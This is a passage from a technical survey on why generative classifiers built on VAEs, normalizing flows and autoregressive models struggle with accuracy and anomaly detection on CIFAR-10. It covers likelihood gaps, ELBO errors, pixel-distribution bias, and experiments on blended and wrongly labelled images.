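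This also suggests why MNIST is easier. Once the digit is known, much of the image is predictable, so the true differences between classes are probably larger relative to the model's errors. Fetaya and colleagues tested this idea by adding photographic backgrounds to the digits.

### Separate VAEs for each class

ABS and the classifier of van de Ven and colleagues train a separate VAE on each class, so these VAEs cannot ignore the label as a shared model can. But the loss of a VAE trained only on cats doesn't measure the density it assigns to dogs, so the method doesn't penalize it for assigning them a high density.

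Only the requirement that its density integrate to one discourages the cat VAE from giving dogs a high likelihood, and this constraint is weak. If the VAE modelled all ten classes perfectly and in equal proportion, its density for any cat image would still be at least a tenth of the true density for cats. Its loss on cats would therefore exceed that of a perfect cat model by at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats per image. For C classes, the maximum increase is log C.

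A VAE trained only on cat images may learn edges, textures and smooth backgrounds that describe dog images just as well, even though it cannot learn what dogs look like. The loss does little to penalize these shared features.

Separate networks also have fewer errors in common. Glow's Jacobian term cancels exactly between classes, but ten VAEs have ten decoders, each with its own errors and each trained on only a tenth of the images. Splitting the data by class can also hurt simpler models. *Masked Autoregressive Flow* reports that fitting a Gaussian to each class instead of one to the whole dataset improved the test log-likelihood by 22 nats on MNIST but worsened it by 337 nats on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that a full Gaussian over 3,072 values has about 4.7 million variances and covariances to estimate, while each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images. VAEs have a different structure,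 so their errors may differ considerably in size.

### The gap needed for a confident label

Even a very confident classifier needs only a small difference between its class likelihoods. Let g be the gap in log-likelihood between the correct class and the best wrong class. If the classes are equally common, the worst case is that all C − 1 wrong classes are tied, which gives

p(y|x) = 1 / (1 + (C − 1)e^(−g))

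For this to be at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

g ≥ log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

where using C instead of C − 1 makes the requirement slightly stricter. With ten classes and 99.999% confidence, δ is 0.00001, and the gap is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats. Fetaya and colleagues give a value of about 6, which corresponds to base-10 logarithms: 1 + 5.

Fetaya and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. A CIFAR-10 image at 3.47 bits per dimension has a negative log-likelihood of about 7,390 nats, so the gap is 0.19% of the total. The model can assign a photograph of a cat a probability near 1 of being a cat, yet give it nearly the same log-likelihood under the label "dog". If log-likelihoods vary by hundreds of nats between real photographs, no threshold can reliably identify the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues' histograms for correct and wrong labels support this.

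The 13.8 nats are a minimum, so a model can produce a larger gap. A gap of 100 nats, however, would mean odds of about 10⁴³ to 1, which is far too confident for a classifier that mislabels 16% of its test images. A well-calibrated classifier, whose confidence matches its accuracy, therefore can't have gaps large enough to make wrong labels stand out.

### Good likelihoods with poor samples

A high likelihood also says little about what else a model considers likely. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge illustrate this by mixing an excellent model p with a terrible one q, such as white noise:

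0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

A mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a model p and 99% from noise still assigns a real image at least one hundredth of the density that p does. Its log-likelihood is therefore lower than p's by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.002 bits per dimension, while the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats.

A model can also produce convincing samples but give new images a very low likelihood, as happens when it stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them. If this model replaces the noise model q in the mixture, the mixture has both convincing samples and a high likelihood.

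The noise in the first mixture would not harm classification, just as in Ravuri and Vinyals's example of a model that produces noise half the time. The argument therefore doesn't explain low accuracy.

High likelihood on the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will reject unfamiliar images. Suppose a model assigns 1% of its probability to another kind of image, and spreads that 1% as a perfect model of those images would. Its average log-likelihood on the training data falls by at most about 0.01 nats per image, which is too little to notice. Yet the other images receive a log-density within 4.61 nats of what the perfect model would give them. If they are easy to predict, their density may exceed that of the training images. This doesn't show that training would actually produce such a model.

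Experiments with PixelCNN++ show a milder version of the same separation. Salimans and colleagues restricted the model to predicting each pixel from a window 15 pixels wide and 8 high. It still reached 3.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, close to the full model's 2.92, but its samples lacked global structure. A model can therefore achieve a competitive likelihood from local detail alone, even though recognising a cat or a truck often depends on its overall shape.

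### Exact densities and unfamiliar images

Perfect densities would guarantee the best possible classification, but they would not guarantee that a threshold on likelihood finds unfamiliar images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show this by changing how the data are represented. If f is an invertible function, the density of the transformed data is

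p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The function stretches some regions and compresses others, so it can reverse which of two images has the higher density. For classification this makes no difference, because the factor cancels between classes, as it does in Glow.

In an extreme case, one can replace each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. The data then fill a cube uniformly, so a density threshold can no longer distinguish one point from another, even though no information has been lost.

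Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by density relies on an unstated assumption about which representation of the data is right. Their argument concerns continuous data and applies less directly to whole-number pixel values, because an invertible relabelling leaves each image's probability unchanged. Even with whole-number values, an image's probability need not match people's sense of whether it is unusual.

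### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

A model could be almost perfect on average and still fail badly under attack. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with an artificial dataset made of a ball and two shells (annuli) around it. The proof relies on the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface.

This example has two equally common classes in d dimensions. Class 0 has a tiny fraction λ₁ of its points inside the ball of radius 1 and the rest in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ. Class 1 has an even smaller fraction λ₂ inside the same ball and the rest in a shell between radius 2 and 3. Points are spread uniformly within each region.

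The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it simplifies by spreading the probability uniformly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ. The inner ball holds only a fraction (1 + Δ)^(−d) of that volume, so the model puts far too little of class 0's probability there.

For instance, let d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, with Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁷. The table gives the share of each class in each region.

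| Region | Class 0, true | Class 0, model | Class 1, true and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ball (radius up to 1) | 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻¹²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Thin shell (1 to 1.1) | Nearly all | Nearly all | None |
| Distant shell (2 to 3) | None | None | Nearly all |

In the inner ball, class 0 is 100 times as common as class 1, so a point there has a 99% probability of belonging to class 0. The model gives class 0 a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ there and predicts class 1. This hardly affects its accuracy, because only about five points in a million belong to class 0 and lie in the inner ball.

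An attacker can exploit the mistake on almost half of all data. Any point in the thin shell belongs to class 0, and the model classifies it correctly. Moving it inwards by no more than 0.1 puts it in the inner ball, where the correct label is still 0 but the model assigns it to class 1. The likelihood doesn't fall, because the model's density for class 0 is the same in both places and in the inner ball the density for class 1 is added to it. A detector that rejects low likelihoods therefore accepts the altered point.

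By the usual measures, this model is excellent. Fetaya and colleagues show that

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ log(1/(1 − λ₁)) and KL(p ‖ q) ≤ λ₁ d log(1 + Δ)

In the example, these bounds are about 0.00001 and 0.003 nats. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence in the second direction, and real image models differ from each other by hundreds of nats. A model that is more accurate by this standard would not necessarily be safer.

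The general proposition holds for any desired closeness in both KL directions, any level of confidence and any size of change Δ, provided the dimension d is high enough. A suitable λ₁ then exists because its lower bound shrinks exponentially with d, while its upper bound shrinks only as 1/d. For more than a third of the data, a change smaller than Δ turns a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one, while the likelihood stays at or above the median. Fetaya and colleagues also rule out trivial cases, such as data packed so tightly that a change of Δ could reach all of it.

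The proposition shows that closeness to the data distribution does not guarantee robustness, even when combined with a test for low likelihood. A detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods might do better. In the numerical example, the altered points gain about 277 nats of log-likelihood, which would make them stand out.

The proposition doesn't show that photographs have this geometry, or that a trained VAE or flow would make this mistake. Fetaya and colleagues note that their example depends on the shape of the data, and they leave open whether real vulnerability comes from the data or the model.

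Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) tested a related property of real images in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They looked for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong while few other images were close enough for an attacker to move into the set. On CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 5.22% of test images. When every pixel value could change by up to 8/255, the share of images in the set or within reach of it was still only 6.28%. On SVHN, with changes of up to 0.01, the share grew from 5.23% to 5.56%, and on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, it grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. In the annulus example, by contrast, an error region containing about five in a million points is within reach of almost half the data.

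Real images therefore don't force every small set of errors to spread in this way. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such limits also depend on the labels, which measuring the images alone leaves out. Prescott and colleagues searched for the set of errors that spreads least, but a trained model's set of errors may spread much further.

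## Errors that come from the variational autoencoder itself

The problems with the likelihood objective affect flows and autoregressive models as well as VAEs, but VAEs also add errors of their own. The classifier compares lower bounds instead of likelihoods, the decoder usually scores an image pixel by pixel, and the encoder may place codes where the prior assigns little probability. Researchers have mostly measured these errors on VAEs trained without labels, so their effect on comparisons between classes is often inferred.

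### The gap between the bound and the likelihood

The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood, and Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall into two parts. Let L[q] be the ELBO with the encoder's distribution q over codes. Let L[q*] be the ELBO with the best distribution of the same type, chosen separately for each image. Then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

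The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises because the codes that could have produced an image may form a shape that no simple Gaussian can match, such as two separate clusters. The second bracket is the amortisation gap, which arises because a single encoder handles every image and rarely outputs the best available Gaussian for a particular one.

Cremer and colleagues found L[q*] by taking trained VAEs and optimising the mean and variance of the code separately for each image. They estimated log p(x) with two slow sampling methods and kept the higher result. They couldn't check these estimates on full-colour CIFAR-10 in a reasonable time, so they rounded every colour value to 0 or 1 and called the result 3-bit CIFAR. The table gives the average gaps in nats on training images, all with binary pixels.

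| Dataset | Images measured | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 100 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The total gap on 3-bit CIFAR is almost four times the 13.8 nats that a ten-class classifier needs for near-certainty, while the gap on MNIST is a fifth of those 13.8 nats. The gap can change the label only if its size differs between classes. If the bound for cat fell 52 nats short and the bound for dog 38, the comparison would be off by 14 nats in favour of dog. Cremer and colleagues trained each VAE on all classes together, so their figures show that such errors are possible but don't measure them.

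The differences might even help a classifier. When every class has its own VAE, the dog encoder was not trained on cats and probably produces poor codes for them, which lowers the bound for the wrong class. The best evidence on the net effect comes from the class-conditional VAEs of van de Ven and colleagues, where sampling more codes added only about 5 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

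Another experiment by Cremer and colleagues shows how much the encoder alone can change the ELBO. They trained a VAE on MNIST, froze its decoder and trained new, very simple encoders. The likelihood stayed at −84.70 nats because it depends only on the decoder and the prior. The ELBO was −129.83 nats with a Gaussian encoder and −97.99 nats with a more flexible one, a difference of about 32 nats.

A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but larger encoders also overfitted, so their bounds were poor on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity for this reason. A more flexible code distribution nearly eliminated the approximation gap on 3-bit CIFAR but left an amortisation gap of 42.12 nats.

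Two 2026 papers report results on encoder error, though neither result concerns classification. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* uses a second network to adjust the encoder for each input, and reports smaller amortisation gaps on synthetic data and real images. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* fits a small statistical model unrelated to images, and finds that the encoder is the main source of error. The approximation gap is only 0.06, while the encoder's bound falls a further 2 to 3 units short.

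### What sampling and latent search correct

With enough codes, importance sampling closes both gaps, provided that the encoder proposes some good ones.

The search in ABS avoids the amortisation gap, but ABS scores only the best code it finds and assumes the same width for the code distribution on every image. To see what this leaves out, suppose that the plausible codes for an image form a narrow Gaussian around the best code z*, with width s_i in coordinate i. The likelihood is then approximately

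log p(x) ≈ log p(x|z*) − ½‖z*‖² + Σ log s_i

The ABS score includes the first two terms and a constant, but omits the last term, which is low when the decoder needs a very precise code to reproduce the image. If one class needs codes twice as precise as another in all eight coordinates, its log-likelihood is lower by 8 log 2, or 5.5 nats, but the ABS score does not include this difference. The score can also exceed the true log-likelihood, so it is no longer strictly a lower bound.

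These errors are probably minor compared with the pixel error, which Schott and colleagues say mostly determines the score on unaltered images. If the gap were the main problem, such a thorough search should also have given ABS better accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Judging an image by its pixel error

A Gaussian decoder turns tiny differences in average pixel error into enormous odds. Suppose the correct class reconstructs a CIFAR-10 image with a mean squared error of 0.0100, and a wrong class with 0.0105, on pixel values from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference in log-likelihood is

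3,072 × (0.0105 − 0.0100) / (2 × 0.1²) = 76.8 nats

or odds of about 10³³ to 1. If the two errors were the other way round, the classifier would be just as certain of the wrong class, unless the KL terms happened to differ by a similar amount.

The extra error can easily come from the background. If a decoder gets the brightness of the sky wrong by 0.05 (about 13 of the 256 levels) across a fifth of the picture, the log-likelihood falls by roughly 77 nats. Missing a 5-by-5-pixel cat's ear, with an error of 0.1 in each colour value, lowers it by about 38 nats. Both figures assume these errors are unrelated to the decoder's other errors. A dog decoder that renders the sky better can therefore give a cat image a higher likelihood than a cat decoder that renders the cat better.

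Such errors are less likely on MNIST because, as Fetaya and colleagues note, the average training image of a class already predicts most of a digit's pixels accurately.

Pixel error also depends heavily on position. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, tested this on VAEs trained without class labels. They shifted traffic signs by up to 10 pixels in each direction, turned faces upside down and rotated pictures of cars by 90 degrees. The VAEs consistently gave the altered images lower likelihoods than the originals. A shifted traffic sign is still the same sign, so its lower likelihood is a fault in a model used for classification. The result for faces is less telling, because an upside-down face is unusual.

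Class-conditional VAEs also provide some evidence. Li and colleagues attacked their airplane-and-frog classifiers with visible changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, and thresholds on the likelihood failed to detect the altered images. They suggested that squared pixel error may not suit natural images. Detection improved greatly when their VAEs modelled the features of a pretrained network instead, but that network had already learned from the labels, so the improvement can't be clearly attributed to the change in error measure. Later experiments replaced the measure more directly.

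### Choosing the variance

With a standard deviation of 1, the difference of 76.8 nats would shrink to 0.77, and the KL terms would often determine the label. No single standard deviation is obviously right. *Latent Constraints* (2017) reports that, depending on the variance and the code length, VAEs tend to produce either blurry reconstructions with plausible new images or sharp reconstructions with bizarre new images.

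Maximum likelihood does give an answer if all pixels share one variance. For D pixel values and a mean squared error of m, the log-likelihood of an image given its code is

−(D/2) [log(2πσ²) + m/σ²]

which is highest when σ² = m. A standard deviation of 0.1 is therefore the best choice when the mean squared error is 0.01, so the large odds in the example aren't the result of an absurd setting.

If each class has its own learned variance, however, the term log(2πσ²) no longer cancels. Suppose class A has a variance of 0.008 because its images are mostly smooth, and class B has a variance of 0.010. If both decoders reconstruct an image with a mean squared error of 0.0085, class A scores 16 nats higher. If both have an error of 0.0095, class B scores 22 nats higher. Both decoders reconstruct the image equally well in each case, so the label depends on how smooth the image is.

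A more serious problem is that the likelihood has no upper limit if the decoder outputs a separate variance for each code. Mattei and Frellsen (2018) prove this in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*. Their construction makes the decoder output the same training image for every code. On half of the code space the variance shrinks towards zero, so the density at that image grows without bound. On the other half the variance stays near 1, which keeps the density of every other training image above some fixed level. The total log-likelihood therefore goes to infinity, even though the model has learned only one image.

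This can happen in practice. When Mattei and Frellsen trained such a VAE on the Frey Faces, a small set of photographs of one man's face, its ELBO appeared to diverge while its performance on new images kept getting worse. Setting a minimum variance ξ fixes the problem, because the log-likelihood of an image then can't exceed −(D/2) log(2πξ). Decoders for binary pixels don't have this problem, because they assign each image a probability, which can't exceed 1.

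Mattei and Frellsen suggest that this difficulty may be why many researchers fix the variance. ABS and the VAEs of van de Ven and colleagues both have a fixed variance, so unbounded likelihoods can't explain their low accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fixed variance could still reduce accuracy by giving the pixel error too much or too little weight.

### Codes that do not match the prior

A VAE's prior is supposed to describe the codes that real images use. To check this, one can average the encoder's distributions over all training images, which gives an overall distribution of codes q(z), and compare it with the prior p(z). The average KL term in the ELBO is

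average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much a code reveals about which image it came from. Training penalises only the sum, together with the reconstruction error, so nothing forces the mismatch KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) to zero.

*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) reports the mismatch between a VAE's codes and its prior on CIFAR-10. The mismatch was 44.7 with a Bernoulli decoder, which treats each pixel's brightness as the probability of a white pixel. It rose to 256.7 when the same network had a Gaussian decoder, which could fit the pixels more closely. Better reconstructions need codes that carry more information about each image, and the added information pulled the codes further from the prior. Replacing the Gaussian distribution of codes with a much more flexible one, built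 from a normalizing flow, did not reduce the mismatch.

Replacing the prior p(z) with q(z), and changing nothing else, would raise the average ELBO on the training images by exactly KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). The wrong prior therefore lowers this VAE's average ELBO by 44.7 or 256.7 nats per image, far more than the 13.8 nats that separate two classes at high confidence. Like the gaps in the bound, this loss affects the label only if it differs between classes, and Rosca and colleagues did not train class-conditional VAEs.

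The decoder gets little training on codes that the prior allows but the encoder hardly ever uses. Rosca and colleagues drew codes from the prior, kept those that were least probable under q(z), and decoded them. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, many of the resulting images had strong white backgrounds. On a coloured version of MNIST, the digits had unusually thick lines. These codes were scattered throughout the prior, so excluding a single region would not avoid them.

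They then computed the ELBO of these odd images. The VAE for coloured MNIST correctly gave them lower values than real images, but the VAEs for CIFAR-10 and CelebA gave them higher values. The likelihood itself therefore fails on simple synthetic images, in this case the VAE's own output. The KL term was generally larger for the odd images than for real ones, so their higher ELBOs must have come from the reconstruction term.

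Poorly trained regions could also cause errors in ABS, because its penalty on a code doesn't depend on whether the encoder ever used nearby codes. The decoder for a wrong class might reconstruct an image from a code that none of its training images would produce. This is less likely with the eight-number codes used for MNIST digits than with the longer codes that colour photographs need. Later experiments on modified classifiers address whether decoders for wrong classes actually reconstruct images well.

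### Bias from the pixel distribution

The white backgrounds point to another source of error. Some decoders give different likelihoods to images that they reconstruct equally well. With a Bernoulli decoder, a pixel of brightness x that the decoder reproduces perfectly contributes

x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x)

to the log-likelihood. This is zero for black and white pixels and −0.69 for a mid-grey one. A completely black image of CIFAR-10 size can therefore score 0, while a uniform mid-grey image can score no higher than −2,129 nats, even with a perfect reconstruction.

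Chauhan and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern with a continuous version of the Bernoulli distribution. A VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned its highest likelihoods to clothing with many black pixels, and assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits, which are mostly black, than to clothing. More accurate sampling doesn't remove this bias, which appeared even with 100 importance samples per image.

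Their correction subtracts the log-likelihood that the image would have if the decoder reproduced it perfectly:

corrected log p(x) = log p(x) − log p(x | perfect reconstruction)

Decoders that predict a separate probability for each of the 256 brightness levels should in theory have no bias when reconstruction is perfect, but the VAEs showed one. Their predictions were more concentrated near black and white, because they can't assign probability to levels beyond the ends of the scale. Chauhan and colleagues corrected this without retraining the VAEs. For each brightness level, they used the training images to calculate the average probability that the VAE gave to that level when it was the right answer.

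They also stretched the contrast of every image so that its 5th percentile of brightness became 0 and its 95th became 1, and clipped values beyond these limits. This step was essential for good results on colour photographs.

The correction's benefit was measured with AUROC, which scores how well a threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the correction produced perfect separation. For a VAE trained on CelebA, it raised the scores against four other sets of photographs from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Across all the VAEs trained on colour images, the average improvement was about 10% to 40%.

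The exception was CIFAR-10, where the corrected scores still ranged from 0.37 to 0.66. A score below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar images tend to have higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. Low-level pixel bias is therefore one cause of bad likelihoods, but removing it isn't enough on CIFAR-10, where these classifiers do poorly.

Subtracting the perfect-reconstruction term can help a classifier reject unfamiliar images, but it can't change which label the classifier picks if all classes use the same pixel distribution. The term then depends only on the image, so it is the same for every class and cancels. The version of the correction based on averages over training images could change the label, since each class would have its own averages. Contrast stretching could also change the label, because it alters the images themselves.

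Chauhan and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was difficult because its classes have little in common and its objects appear in no fixed position. To test the first part of this idea, they trained separate VAEs on airplanes, ships, frogs and deer, much as ABS does. With the correction, these VAEs scored 6 to 20 points higher on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect, than the one trained on all ten classes, but they still scored lower than the VAEs for faces, cars and traffic signs. The unfamiliar images in this test came from other datasets. They did not test the airplane VAE on images of ships, for example, although a CIFAR-10 classifier has to make that kind of comparison.

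## Controlled experiments on blended images, wrong labels and added backgrounds

Normalizing flows have none of the errors peculiar to VAEs, so if a flow gives high likelihoods to meaningless images, those errors can't be the cause. Fetaya and colleagues tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow, by blending pairs of images, scoring images under the wrong label, and putting photographs behind MNIST digits. Their smaller PixelCNN++ experiment covered only training and accuracy. They did not test a VAE, so any conclusion about VAEs is an inference from their results.

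These experiments used Glow models trained with the added classification loss, which had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 84%. The failures below therefore occur in models that classify fairly well.

### Blends of two images

The interpolation experiment takes two images x₀ and x₁ from different classes and mixes them pixel by pixel:

x_α = (1 − α) x₀ + α x₁

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes gradually from one image into the other. Fetaya and colleagues tracked the likelihood and the class probabilities along the way. Their detector rejected any image that needed more than 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST or 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Every MNIST test digit passes, but only 78.6% of CIFAR-10 test images do. Because the CIFAR-10 detector rejects so many real photographs, it ought to have a good chance of catching blends.

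On MNIST, the model behaved as hoped. Over 1,487 pairs, the average likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either digit, and the probabilities of both original classes dropped quickly. Fetaya and colleagues checked 100 values of α for each pair. Every blend passed the threshold in only 0.5% of pairs, or about seven.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,179 pairs and gave the opposite result. The blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real images, and all of them passed. The predicted class changed smoothly from one label to the other, without the sharp drop in confidence seen on MNIST.

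The pairs behind the 100% figure almost certainly came mostly from images that pass the threshold. If they had come from all test images, about 38% of the pairs would have included at least one image that fails, and blends very close to that image would usually have failed too. The result therefore means that a blend of two accepted photographs is always accepted, so the threshold still fails completely to detect double exposures.

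Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the model "mashes" the classes together. Each class has its own Gaussian in Glow's latent space, but an image can be blended gradually from one class into another without passing through a region of low likelihood.

### Why a blend can score high

Even a simple Gaussian density favours blends. Its log-density at an image is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which is a distance measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between pixels. By ordinary geometry, the squared distance from the mean to the midpoint of two images is the average of the two images' squared distances, minus a quarter of the squared distance M² between them. Halving this and changing the sign gives

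log p(midpoint) = ½ [log p(x₀) + log p(x₁)] + M²/8

The midpoint's log-density is therefore always higher than the average of the endpoints' log-densities. For example, under a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the points −2 and 2 each have a log-density 2 nats below the peak. They are 4 apart, so the log-density at their midpoint is 4²/8 = 2 nats higher, which is the peak.

This effect is large in high dimensions. If a Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the data, the average M² between two independent images is twice the number of dimensions, whatever the distribution of the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the midpoint gains 768 nats on average, or 0.36 bits per dimension.

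A high density at the midpoint doesn't mean the model would generate such an image. Nearly all samples from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 standard deviations from the mean. The midpoint between two samples lies about 39 away, in a region with higher density but so little volume that samples almost never fall there. *Principled Interpolation in Normalizing Flows* (2020) illustrates this with Glow trained on celebrity faces. Images from the middle of a straight line between two faces' latent codes resemble an average face.

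One might expect separate Gaussians for separate classes to prevent this, since a blend of a cat and a dog would fall between the clusters. But suppose two classes have the same covariance in d dimensions, and their centres are a Mahalanobis distance D apart. Moving to the midpoint then changes the log-density by about

d/4 − D²/8

on average. The first term comes from variation within the classes and the second from the separation between them. With d = 3,072, blends are more likely than real images unless the centres are at least 78 standard deviations apart. A separation of 10 is already enough to classify all but about one image in 3.5 million correctly, yet it lowers the midpoint's advantage only from 768 nats to about 755. A model can therefore classify almost perfectly and still prefer blends.

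This calculation only partly carries over to deep models. Glow is Gaussian in its latent space, but the blends are averages of pixels, and Glow's invertible steps don't generally map the average of two images to the average of their codes. The Jacobian term also varies between images. If Glow behaved like a Gaussian over pixels, blends would gain hundreds of nats, but Fetaya and colleagues found only a small average rise. The Gaussian case shows that blends can receive high likelihoods without any fault in training, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect in a trained network.

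Averaging also makes images easier to predict. Averaging two unrelated images of similar contrast halves the variance of the pixel values, so contrast falls by about 29%. Fine details weaken in the same way. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports that adjusting the contrast of unfamiliar images shifts the likelihoods that Glow, a flow model, gives them.

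A VAE with a Gaussian decoder could benefit from this too. Suppose its decoder reconstructs each of two photographs with a mean squared error of 0.010, mostly because it misses fine detail. If the decoder can also produce the blend of those two reconstructions, and the errors are uncorrelated, the mean squared error for the blended photograph is only 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower error raises the reconstruction log-likelihood by 768 nats, before any change in the KL term. This gain depends on whether the decoder can produce the blend. An MNIST decoder with a code of eight numbers, trained on a single digit class, probably can't draw two overlapping digits, but a decoder for varied photographs may come much closer to producing a blend.

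### Blends measured on other models, including a VAE

Several other studies used AUROC to compare the likelihoods of real CIFAR-10 images and blends of CIFAR-10 images. AUROC here is the chance that a random real test image has a higher likelihood than a random blend.

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, compared Glow and PixelCNN++ with an energy-based model. Such a model gives each image a number, its energy, and the density is proportional to e^(−energy). Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates, so it directly counters misplaced density. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) adds results for a class-conditional Glow and JEM, an energy-based model also trained to classify.

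The measurement on a VAE comes from *VAEBM* (2020). The VAE is NVAE, which has several groups of latent codes and Gaussian pixel distributions and was trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. The paper's own model, also called VAEBM, adds an energy function to NVAE.

| Model | Family | AUROC on blends | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, class-conditional | Flow | 0.45 | *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* |
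| Glow, no labels | Flow | 0.51 | *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* |
| Glow | Flow | 0.59 | Du and Mordatch |
| NVAE | VAE | 0.64 | *VAEBM* |
| JEM | Energy-based, trained with labels | 0.65 | *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* |
| VAEBM | VAE with an energy function | 0.70 | *VAEBM* |
| Energy-based model, no labels | Energy-based | 0.70 | Du and Mordatch |
| PixelCNN++ | Autoregressive | 0.71 | Du and Mordatch |

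Glow stays near chance in all three measurements, which agrees with Fetaya and colleagues. Giving it the labels did not help. The two Glow scores reported without mention of labels differ by 0.08, so differences of that size between other models may not mean much either.

NVAE assigns a higher likelihood to a real photograph than to a blend 64% of the time. That would make a poor detector, but the likelihood does tend to be higher for real images, so not every VAE behaves like Glow. The result doesn't show how ten small VAEs, each trained on one class, would score the same blends, because NVAE has a different architecture and learned all the classes together, so its score concerns p(x) rather than p(x|y).

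Du and Mordatch offer a reason why flows should have trouble with blends. A flow transforms a connected Gaussian distribution into the data distribution and can't split it into disconnected pieces. If the images form separate groups, some density has to remain on the bridges between them. Du and Mordatch make a similar point about VAEs, whose images also depend on a simple prior. But a bridge can be extremely thin, so this constraint alone doesn't explain why ordinary blends should be as likely as real images. PixelCNN++ doesn't transform a connected distribution this way, and its score of 0.71 is still far from reliable.

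Later energy-based models made little progress on blends. The highest score for blends in the comparison in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) is 0.72, from a model called CLEL, which scores 0.98 on the much easier task of telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. *VAEBM* lists one higher score, 0.82, for HDGE, an energy-based model that learns from labels.

An ordinary discriminative network can detect blended images better than most of these models, although recognising images that fall between classes was supposed to be a strength of generative classifiers. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* also reports a detector that rejects images when the classifier's highest class probability is low. With a Wide-ResNet, a standard discriminative network, this detector scored 0.77 on blends, compared with 0.61 for the class-conditional Glow.

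The same paper also tested a score based on how steeply the log-likelihood changes around an image. The idea was that real images should lie where the density changes slowly. For the class-conditional Glow, the AUROC on blends was 0.01, an almost perfect separation in the wrong direction, because the log-likelihood nearly always changed more slowly around blends than around real photographs. That Glow model therefore responds differently to the two, even though its likelihood barely separates them. Reversing the rule would catch nearly all the blends, but someone would have to know in advance to reverse it. With JEM, the original rule worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78.

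### Images under the wrong label

Blends are artificial, but real images with wrong labels expose a similar problem. A model should give a photograph of a cat a low likelihood under the class "dog". Fetaya and colleagues plotted one histogram of images' likelihoods under their true classes and another of their likelihoods under the best-scoring wrong class, and the two nearly coincide. Even when the model classifies an image correctly, the image's likelihood under the wrong class is high enough to be typical of correctly labeled images.

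The average CIFAR-10 test image takes about 3.53 bits per dimension, so its log-likelihood could fall by about 1,000 nats before it reached the detection limit of 4.0 bits per dimension. That margin is about seventy times the 13.8-nat gap that a confident classifier needs.

Overlapping histograms are not evidence against the model's accuracy, however, because they pool all the images and hide how the two values for each image compare. If every image lost exactly 14 nats under its best wrong label, the two histograms would look identical at this scale, yet the classifier would make no mistakes. The comparison also uses only the most favourable of the nine wrong classes, and a truck scored as a frog may well lose more than a truck scored as an automobile.

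What the histograms do rule out is checking a proposed label by its own likelihood alone, without the likelihoods under the other labels.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Fetaya and colleagues therefore built an intermediate dataset. They kept the MNIST digits and labels but replaced the black background with a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph, reduced in size and converted to greyscale. A classifier could ignore this unrelated background and classify the digit using the same pixels as before, but a generative model must account for every background pixel.

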